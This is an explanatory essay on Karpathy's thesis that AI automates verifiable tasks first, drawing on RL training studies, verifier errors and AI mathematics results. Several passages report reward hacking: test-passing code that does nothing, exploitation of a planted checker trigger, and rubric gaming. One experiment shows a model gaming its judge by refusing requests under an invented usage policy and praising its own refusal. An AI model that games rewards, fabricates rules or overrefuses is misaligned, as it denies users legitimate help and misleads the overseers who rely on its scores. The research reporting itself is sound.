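# Karpathy's verifiability thesis: that AI automates first what can be verified

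## What Karpathy claimed and how he later qualified it

Andrej Karpathy's verifiability thesis is a claim about which work artificial intelligence (AI) will automate first. In November 2025 he argued that the best predictor of whether AI will automate a task is the task's verifiability, meaning how easily a computer can repeat attempts at it and score them. He used the claim to explain why AI systems are excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder, and he offered it as a way to forecast which jobs will change. Karpathy is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla. He joined Anthropic in May 2026, where, Fortune (2026) reported, he will start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training.

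The argument rests on how neural networks learn. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. It multiplies its input by the weights, sets negative results to zero and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. To set the weights, engineers choose an objective, measure how far the output falls short of it, and use an algorithm called gradient descent to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the shortfall. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing.

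Reinforcement learning (RL) is a further stage of training. The model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People can supply the reward by rating answers, but this is slow and expensive. A verifier supplies it automatically. It can be an answer key for a mathematics problem, a test suite for code, or a program that checks formal proofs. The simulated setting for this training, including its tasks, tools and scoring, is called an environment.

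### The argument of November 2025

Karpathy (2025) published the argument, titled *Verifiability*, as a post on X and an entry on his blog. He thinks the closest historical precedent for AI is computing, because both automate the processing of digital information, although others liken AI to electricity or the industrial revolution. He argues that the best way to forecast the effect of computers on jobs in the 1980s would have been to look at specifiability, the degree to which a person can write a task down as explicit rules. Typing, bookkeeping and the work of human calculators were highly specifiable, so programmers could write programs for them by hand. Karpathy calls such programs Software 1.0.

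Neural networks provide a second way to create a program. An engineer specifies an objective, and gradient descent searches possible programs for one that does well against it. Karpathy calls the result Software 2.0. In the passage of the X post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), he describes these as programs that nobody could hope to write by hand. A simple example is telling cats from dogs in photographs. No one can state the rule in terms of pixels, but an engineer can count how many labelled photographs a network classifies correctly.

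Because the new method needs an objective and a way to measure success against it, Karpathy infers that verifiability is now the feature to look for in deciding which tasks are most open to it. Engineers can optimise the measure directly, as they do with accuracy in image classification, or they can use RL. How open a task is to the method depends on how far an AI can "practice" it. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score any attempt).

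Making a program run faster without breaking it meets all three conditions. In March 2026, by Willison's account, Shopify's chief executive Tobias Lütke used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, a widely used piece of the company's software. The agent ran around 120 experiments in about two days and could return to a saved copy of the code whenever a change failed. A benchmark timed each version, and 974 unit tests checked that it still worked. The final version did its main job 53% faster. The model's weights did not change, so this was search, not training, but a laboratory could turn the same set-up into a training environment with little effort.

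Choosing a strategy for a company meets none of these conditions. The market does not return to its earlier state after a bad decision, one attempt takes years, and no program can separate the effect of the strategy from luck. Essay writing meets all but one of them. A model can start again at will and write thousands of drafts in an afternoon, but there is no automatic way to score them. Much of the later argument over the thesis concerns tasks like this.

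The third condition demands little, as one of Karpathy's own examples shows. Alongside mathematics and code, he lists the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure viewing time exactly, but it is hardly a standard of correctness, and a system that maximises it may serve viewers badly. Verifiability in his sense requires an automatic score, but the score need not capture what anybody wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits the difference between the two.

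Karpathy says models can still improve at tasks without a verifier in two ways. Training on other tasks may carry over, which researchers call generalisation or transfer. He calls this "magic" and hopes it will happen. Models may also imitate records of people doing the work, which he considers a weaker means. He expects the result to be a "jagged frontier" of uneven ability, with rapid progress on verifiable tasks, possibly past the best human experts, and slower progress on creative and strategic work and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense.

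He closes by writing that "Software 1.0 easily automates what you can specify" and "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify." The word "easily" makes this a claim about which work is easier to automate, and therefore about which work is automated first. He does not claim that unverifiable work can never be automated, and the two fallbacks would make no sense if he did. Dubach reads him the same way in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, writing that verifiability "mainly sets the order".

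### Earlier versions of the idea

Karpathy had held a form of this view for eight years. In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, he expected neural networks to spread first wherever "repeated evaluation is possible and cheap" and the algorithm is hard to design explicitly. His examples included image recognition, speech recognition, machine translation and the game of Go.

The 2017 version was looser. Engineers mostly built translation and speech systems by fitting networks to pairs of inputs and human-made outputs, and Karpathy then counted matching such a dataset as a perfectly good objective. By 2025 he treated imitation only as a substitute for verification, which requires a process that can score *any* attempt, including one no human has ever made. The narrower version is better because if agreement with human examples were enough, every task that leaves plenty of records would be verifiable,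 and the thesis would exclude almost nothing. The distinction is still somewhat blurred, though, because he continues to list classification accuracy, which depends on human labels, among the objectives.

In July 2025, four months before Karpathy's post, the AI researcher Jason Wei made a similar argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei observes that checking an answer is often much less work than finding it. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, and a claim about diet can be harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Since RL can optimise whatever a verifier can score, Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional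 to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties.

| Wei's property | What it requires | Nearest of Karpathy's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Rewardable |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | Efficient |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at the same time | Efficient |
| Low noise | The check tracks real quality closely | None |
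| Continuous reward | The check ranks solutions by how good they are | None |

Unlike Wei, Karpathy requires that a task can be reset. Wei mostly has in mind problems with a fixed statement, which are easy to restart, but the requirement matters a great deal for work on patients, customers or machinery. Wei's speed requirement also applies only to the check, whereas Karpathy's efficiency requirement covers the whole attempt, which can be slow even when the check is quick. Karpathy has no equivalent of Wei's low-noise requirement, which viewing time fails as a measure of a good video.

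Wei's wording is the stronger of the two. He writes, without a softening adverb, that all tasks "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI", and he expects any solvable problem with all five properties to fall within a few years. Limiting the claim to solvable tasks makes it harder to refute, because one can always call a stubborn problem impossible. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because benchmarks include very few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with. As Wei himself remarks, a benchmark that nobody could score easily would struggle to become popular.

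Wei adds that people can make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance, a point Karpathy later accepted. With an answer key, a computer can instantly mark answers to a competition problem, and with a thorough set of test cases it can do the same for a coding exercise.

### What Karpathy added afterwards

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, which Willison (2025) excerpted on 19 December, Karpathy (2025) names RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the new major stage in training language models. Models trained on math and code puzzles developed strategies that look like reasoning, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations. Karpathy argues that imitation could hardly have produced these strategies, because nobody knows what sequence of steps is best for a language model, so the model has to find what works by trial and error. Labs could also run RLVR for much longer than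 training on human ratings, and he credits it with most of the year's progress.

In the review, Karpathy says that models "spike" in the vicinity of verifiable domains, which allows for some transfer to neighbouring tasks, but he does not say how far it extends. He also calls the rewards objective and "non-gameable". "Non-gameable" is too strong, because a model can pass an objective test suite with code that does nothing except satisfy the tests. Karpathy himself called RL reward functions "super sus" and easy to game in a separate post, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

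In an April 2026 post, Karpathy added a second factor, the commercial value of a task. He was explaining why people disagree so sharply about how capable AI is, and pointed out that OpenAI's free voice mode could fumble very simple questions while the company's paid coding agent restructured an entire code base in an hour. In the part of the post that Willison reproduced, he gives two reasons for AI's strength in technical work. Coding has explicit rewards, since unit tests either pass or fail, whereas writing is much harder to judge explicitly. Coding is also worth more to business customers, so the largest share of the AI companies' staff works on improving it.

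Later that month, at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Karpathy combined the two explanations. In the edited transcript he posted, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he says he wrote about verifiability to understand why a model can refactor 100,000 lines of code and still advise walking to a car wash. He attributes the pattern to some combination of "verifiable" plus "labs care". Labs build training environments for skills that people will pay for, and they leave out many tasks that would be easy to score because the skills are not useful enough. He also thinks added training data produced the improvement in chess.

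Karpathy also complains that AI-written code works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. He repeatedly asked a model to simplify a small training program of his, and it could not. Code is the standard example of a verifiable domain, so the failure indicates that only particular qualities of a result, such as whether it passes the tests, are verifiable, and not a whole field of work. Karpathy thinks training probably included no reward for aesthetics, or not a good enough one. He sees no fundamental obstacle and says the labs "just haven't done it yet".

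When the interviewer asked which professions were safer, Karpathy answered that almost everything "can be made verifiable to some extent", but that this is harder for some tasks than others. For writing, he suggested using a council of language models as judges. Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), a transcript closer to the spoken words, includes his next remark, "Everything is automatable", which drew laughter and is missing from the edited version. In the same transcript, he says that LLMs "can easily automate what you can verify". The edited version drops "easily", which makes the claim sound more absolute than it was. It is unclear when a dependable judge for writing will exist. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, a report on the April post, mentions rumours from the previous summer that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" for all domains, and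 adds that nothing concrete had shipped.

A summary of the talk that Karpathy published includes a formula in which a spike in capability is roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. He did not say this on stage. An AI model wrote the summary from the transcript and his earlier posts, and he read it and found no glaring mistakes before publishing it. The formula is weak as mathematics. None of the four quantities has a unit, and economic value is counted twice, because in the talk it is the reason laboratories pay attention in the first place. Taken literally, the formula also implies that capability can never spike on a task with no verifiability, which contradicts the two fallbacks in the original post.

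### What would count against the thesis

These additions make the account more realistic but harder to refute. In the November version, a forecaster had to examine the task. Now the forecaster must also know what a few companies chose to train on, and the thesis can explain any outcome. If AI remains bad at a task that is easy to score, a defender can say that the labs did not prioritise it. Success at a task that is hard to score can be put down to skills that generalised from elsewhere, to training data that covered the task, or to a panel of model judges that made it verifiable. Karpathy's example of untidy code illustrates the problem. A computer can count the lines of a program and confirm that it still passes its tests, so simplification looks at least partly rewardable by his own conditions, yet AI's failure at it does not count against the thesis.

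"Verifiable plus labs care" explains almost nothing about a single failure after the fact. It is more useful for comparing cases where the amount of attention is known. Karpathy made a claim in the same talk that allows such a comparison. He told start-up founders that a verifiable task stays tractable even if the big laboratories ignore it, because anyone with varied data and environments can train a model on it and get something that works pretty well. Suppose a competent team did this for a neglected task, with a sound verifier and plenty of attempts, and the model still performed poorly. Lack of attention could not explain the failure, because the team had supplied it.

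The thesis could also be tested on a task that laboratories badly want to improve but cannot score well. If they put as much money and staff into it as into coding, and progress came just as fast, verifiability would not help explain the pace of progress. Evidence of effort has to come from budgets, hiring or the number of environments a company built, because inferring it from the model's performance would be circular. The cleanest comparison keeps the model, the task and the effort the same and changes only how reliable the reward is.

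Karpathy's remark that almost everything can be made verifiable turns the thesis into a claim that AI will first automate the tasks for which a good verifier is easy to build. This is still a forecast, provided somebody ranks the tasks by how hard they are to score before looking at how well AI does them. Karpathy's three conditions identify what to look for but supply no scale, so two careful people could rank a task such as drafting a contract quite differently.

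## Training experiments: learning with and without an automatic check

Training experiments can test the thesis more closely than Karpathy's examples do, because researchers can change the reward and nothing else. A numerical example of one RLVR step makes the results easier to follow.

### One step of training

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task and two of them pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, give the formula, which apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is:

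score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Each pass therefore gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

All three of Karpathy's conditions matter to this calculation. The task must be resettable so that all eight attempts start from the same point and can be compared fairly. A model that negotiated with eight different customers might succeed twice because two of them were easy to please. Efficiency matters most on hard tasks. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, only about 8% of its groups contain a success, so it needs roughly 100 attempts to produce each group it can learn from. That is practical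 if an attempt takes a minute of computing, but not if it requires a clinical trial. The task must be rewardable because the formula requires a number for every attempt. A graded score, which Wei lists as a separate property, also helps because eight failing programs may still pass different shares of the tests.

The score applies to an attempt as a whole. Karpathy complained about this in October 2025, a month before his verifiability post, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his example, a model attempts a mathematics problem about a hundred times and gets the right answer three times. Training then reinforces every step of those three attempts, including any wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields a single number, whereas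 a person would review which parts had gone well.

He still rates RL above imitation, so his objection is mainly that RL is wasteful. A useless step that appears equally often in good and bad attempts is rewarded in some and penalized in others, and over enough attempts the effects roughly cancel. Learning this way takes a great many attempts, so the efficiency condition is stricter than it first appears.

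### When the check is wrong

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and the verifier accepts all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the model is rewarded for 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones. Only about 17% of the rewarded attempts are right, even though the verifier rejects 95% of the wrong ones.

The harm depends on whether the 495 wrongly accepted answers have anything in common. If the verifier errs at random, any given wrong approach is rewarded one time in twenty, while a right approach is rewarded every time, so training still favours the right approach in the long run. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a rule for this case. Learning goes in the right direction as long as the rate of wrong acceptances and the rate of wrong rejections add up to less than 1. In the example they add up to 0.05.

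Some models can learn despite a surprising amount of random error in their training rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Its score on a set of 500 competition problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. The performance of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

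Now suppose that the 495 wrong attempts all use the same trick, such as recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. The trick always earns a reward, so training reinforces it along with the real solutions, and the model already uses the trick five times as often as it finds a real solution. Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the review, planted flaws of this kind in a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the word "python" was enough to earn a reward, the model ended with 0.6% of its answers right, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When a planted trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A checker's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will learn from it.

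Even in mathematics and code, verifiers make many errors. An audit of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected found that 38.5% were correct. Most often, the checkers had rejected these correct answers because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Unit tests tend instead to accept wrong code. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repair tasks, an attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), on training models to pick the best of several answers, reports larger gains in mathematics than in code and attributes the difference partly to incomplete tests.

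### Transfer to tasks outside the training

Karpathy expects AI to learn unverifiable work through transfer from other tasks and through imitation. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how training by RL and by imitation affects other skills. They gave the same mathematics problems to two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base. One copy was trained by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, after the researchers had removed those with wrong answers.

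Both copies improved at mathematics. Their average score on four tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with RL and to 49.8% with imitation. On a coding test, RL raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with RL and fell to 21.1% with imitation. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a smaller model. RL with a symbolic checker raised its score on school mathematics problems it had not been trained on from 83% to 88%, whereas the score after imitation alone was 82%.

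These results only partly support Karpathy's low opinion of imitation. He meant imitating people at the job being automated, but here the model was trained by imitation on mathematics and then tested on other subjects. A computer can also score all of the tests, so they measure transfer between verifiable tasks, while testing the thesis requires measuring transfer to tasks that are harder to verify, like essay writing.

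Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to testing that. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies solved mathematics problems, and an answer checker supplied the reward. Others answered open-ended chat prompts, and the reward came from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score whole answers. The two conversation tests in the table measure how often a model judge prefers the tested model's answers to those of a comparison model.

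| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with an answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics problems produced 45% of the gain that chat training produced on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. More verifiable training did not add to this transfer. A model trained on 46 times as many verifiable questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

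The results in the mathematics column fit the thesis poorly. Training on chat, with a reward model that was never given an answer key, improved mathematics almost exactly as much as practice with a checker did. The checker had a clear advantage only on the hardest competition problems, where the scores were 14.3% and 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already recognise sound reasoning. It is also possible that these models can do more mathematics than their scores show, and that almost any training brings this ability out. *When Domains Interact* (2026) offers some evidence for this. The same base model gained about 20 percentage points in mathematics whichever of four subjects it practised, while its skill at logic and puzzles improved mainly when it practised them directly.

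### Rubrics and model judges

Karpathy's remark that almost everything can be made verifiable depends largely on using language models as judges. A rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer, can guide such a judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write rubrics for individual questions in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, as the judge. They tested the medical training on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors.

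| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, with no further guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, and they helped most when they were based on a reference answer, which is roughly an answer key. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models, so some of the gain could come from learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly.

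A rubric can also reward the wrong thing even when the judge makes no mistakes. One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. Its rubric has six positive criteria worth 22 points in total, including 5 points for stating a safe dose. If the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, an answer that satisfies the other five criteria but omits the dose earns 77%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a cause of reward hacking, since a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones.

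Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a judge wrongly marks a criterion as met. They trained the same model with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, and had three frontier models re-mark the answers. They then calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the judge were rejected by all three models. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

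The better judge solved only part of the problem. When strong judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answer to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly did not penalize those faults, so applying them more strictly could not help.

Judges without rubrics can fail more dramatically. Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which a model suddenly seemed to solve every math problem it was given. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge gave them full marks. He thought training against a model judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100, which was too pessimistic. Even with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues saw HealthBench scores improve for about 200 steps before they fell.

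Training with a better judge can also make a model better at deceiving. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that give a score immediately with judges that reason first. Both kinds were trained on scores from a stronger judge, and the reasoning judges also learned from its written reasoning. Models soon learned to exploit the immediate judges. A small Llama model trained with a reasoning judge learned to earn high scores even from the stronger judge by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. On a public creative writing test judged by a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the Llama model beat the comparison model about 90% of the time and ranked above several frontier models.

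Karpathy proposes scoring writing with a council of language models, but a council helps only if its members make different mistakes. This is a serious difficulty, because one study in Gupta and Joshi's review estimated that nine frontier models used as judges were only about as informative as two independent judges.

### Models that check proofs

Model judges have done better with mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no answer key or test suite can mark. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek had mathematicians grade a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a model to predict the grades. This grader could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low grade while citing flaws that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. By that model's scoring,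 the quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

They then used the grader as the reward for a model that wrote proofs. The model also had to assess its own work, and 24% of its reward depended on doing so honestly. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these results do not rest on the grader's scores. They are partly due to heavy computing at test time, since the system kept 64 candidate proofs for each problem and revised them for up to 16 rounds.

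Proofs may be unusually suited to this approach. Experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and a reader can find a gap without knowing the correct solution. Here people built a fairly good automatic check for a task that had none, with some expert marking at the start. In the last two rounds of training, all the labels were automatic. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own answers is enough to improve them.

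Proof graders still fail. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites cases in which a system repeatedly revised a proof and settled on a wrong solution that its own grader accepted as essentially correct. Some candidate graders for *QED-Nano* (2026), a small model for writing proofs, could not apply the marking scheme reliably.

### Whether RLVR adds ability or reliability

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so RLVR has to start from something the model can already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR also doesn't teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it before training. They counted a problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts was right. Models trained by RLVR beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base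 models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

A model given many attempts may reach a right answer by guessing, so the researchers also read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved, it had produced at least one valid argument for 24. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but leaves it unable to find some others. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve. This complicates Karpathy's ranking, because imitation may add abilities that RLVR only makes reliable.

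*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a reply based on how errors multiply. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, or practically never. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed 12% of the time. On this account, the model becomes able to solve long problems by getting more reliable at steps it could already do, and part of the dispute is about whether to call that a new skill.

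The direct evidence is mixed. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 32, but in Yue and colleagues' experiments the base model often pulled ahead only with more than 32 attempts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent at the start of RL and appeared during it, alongside many that training only strengthened. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills they already had, and calls it unclear whether they can learn completely new ones.

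Improving reliability may be enough for automation, since an employer has little use for a system that is right once in 128 attempts unless something can pick out the right answer. The dispute matters more for Karpathy's suggestion that AI may surpass the best human experts at verifiable tasks, which would be harder to explain if training only made existing solutions more frequent.

### What a controlled experiment can isolate

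Mahmoud and colleagues did two medical training runs with the same model and prompts, but the judges providing the reward differed in reliability, so the reward is the likely cause of any lasting difference between the runs. This is close to the test that the thesis most needs. HealthBench scores peaked at 0.293 with the weak judge and then fell, while with the strong judge they reached 0.316 and were still rising. The more reliable reward produced more learning, as the thesis predicts, though the difference is modest.

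A comparison with the untrained model is much less informative. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Without the random run, a researcher would have credited the verifier with the whole improvement. Models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause, which affects much of the evidence because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

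Experiments of this kind cannot explain why AI is better at one whole field than at another. Coding and corporate strategy differ in how easily a computer can score them, but also in how much relevant text models are trained on, how long an attempt takes and how much money laboratories have spent. Researchers can weaken a coding model's verifier and find that the model learns less, but they have no perfect verifier for strategy with which to test whether a strategy model would catch up. The experiments therefore show that a good check helps where one exists, but not how much of the gap between fields comes from the lack of one.

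## Observed performance: whether AI is strongest where answers can be checked

Outside controlled experiments, verifiable tasks are usually also the ones AI labs focus on. AI's strength at code and competition mathematics is therefore weak evidence for the thesis, since heavy training alone could explain it. Tasks that are verifiable but get little attention from labs, or the reverse, are more informative. The table sorts some examples, several of them from Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), an essay arguing that automating AI research will not quickly lead to superintelligence.

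| | Heavily trained | Lightly trained |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Competition mathematics and code with tests: very strong. Chess, after a lab added data: much improved | The car-wash question: often wrong. The card game Dominion: weak |
| Hard to verify | Conversational writing: fluent, but quality is hard to measure | Negotiating or raising money for a start-up: little evidence |

The car-wash question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but in April 2026 leading models might still recommend walking. Anyone with an answer key could mark the question instantly, so a lack of verifiability does not explain the mistake. Labs can also correct a model's answer to a famous question without correcting its answers to similar ones. Karpathy says they have already patched an earlier mistake, miscounting the letters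 in "strawberry".

Chess is a cleaner case because there is evidence of what changed. According to Karpathy, OpenAI added a large amount of chess data to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chess was just as easy to verify before the change. The model improved by predicting records of games rather than by playing against a verifier. The example shows that the developer's attention matters and that imitation can also produce a spike in ability.

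A test of verifiability itself would compare mathematics with a task that labs have trained just as heavily but cannot score well. Conversational writing comes closest. Labs have trained models on people's ratings of their answers since about 2022, and they compete for votes on LM Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. But conversational writing has still received less training than mathematics, because automatic rewards let labs run RLVR for much longer than training on ratings. Verifiability helps determine how much training a task receives, so some of what looks like an effect of labs' attention is an indirect effect of verifiability.

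Reed suggests that AI is strong at code because the internet is full of it, while records of people doing most other jobs are scarce. For instance, the internet has plenty of advice about negotiation but few records of complete negotiations. He finds that Claude writes convincingly about Dominion strategy but is not great at the game, and compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Dominion is a poor example of missing data, since a computer could simulate as many games as a lab wanted. Negotiation is a better example, but it is also hard to verify, so AI's difficulty with it fits both Reed's explanation and Karpathy's.

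Reed also gives an idea of how much work it takes to target a task in training. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes an engineer spending about a week on an environment that corrects a single failure in a leading model. Labs therefore have good reason to ignore many tasks that would be easy to score.

The timing of progress does not settle the matter either, because several things changed at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that, on three measures of ability, models that reason before answering improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Labs began to use more RL around this time, but they also gave models more computing power for each answer, and models began to write out their reasoning. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, even though a computer can score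 those problems too.

### Mathematics and proof checkers

The best support for the thesis comes from mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI also released two AI results in theoretical computer science. The first, in October, was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to a problem. The second, in November, was a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes. All three results have versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

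A proof in Lean is a piece of code. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and shows that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean's checker confirms that this equation follows from the rules of arithmetic and that 2(a + b) meets the definition of "even". It rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Checking a proof requires no insight into why it works, and the checker is a program small enough for experts to examine closely.

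Formal proof meets all of Karpathy's conditions. A model can start again at will, a computer can usually check an attempt much faster than a person could, and every attempt gets a verdict. Proof checkers are also far more reliable than most other verifiers. They accept practically no invalid proofs, so the rewards stay accurate even when successes are very rare.

Lean has limits as a source of reward. It checks that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote in code, but a person still has to check that the statement expresses the theorem they meant. A small mistake in a definition can turn a famous problem into a trivial one. The basic pass-or-fail result also provides no reward for promising attempts that fail.

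Checking a finished result in Lean shows that it is correct, but not how the model learned to find it. DeepSeek's system for ordinary-language proofs reached a very high standard using a trained grader instead of a formal checker. AI labs have also given mathematics a great deal of attention. The 2026 results are what the thesis predicts, but they come from a field where every factor in the table favours AI.

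The first Lean version of the Riemann proof ran to 17.4 million lines. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. In April, Karpathy had complained that models could not simplify even a small training program. Simplifying a formal proof is unusually easy to verify, because a computer can count the lines and confirm after every change that the proof still works. The comparison is loose because the model and the task both differ, but it suggests that AI can simplify when the goal is as plain as fewer lines. A shorter proof may still be hard for a person to understand.

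For many mathematicians, the point of the work is understanding. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but write that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When people solved a famous problem, the solution was a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that a stream of rushed solutions will leave nobody to do this work.

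Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, which are basic building blocks in algebra, took thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He thinks interpreting what an AI produces may also take a whole community.

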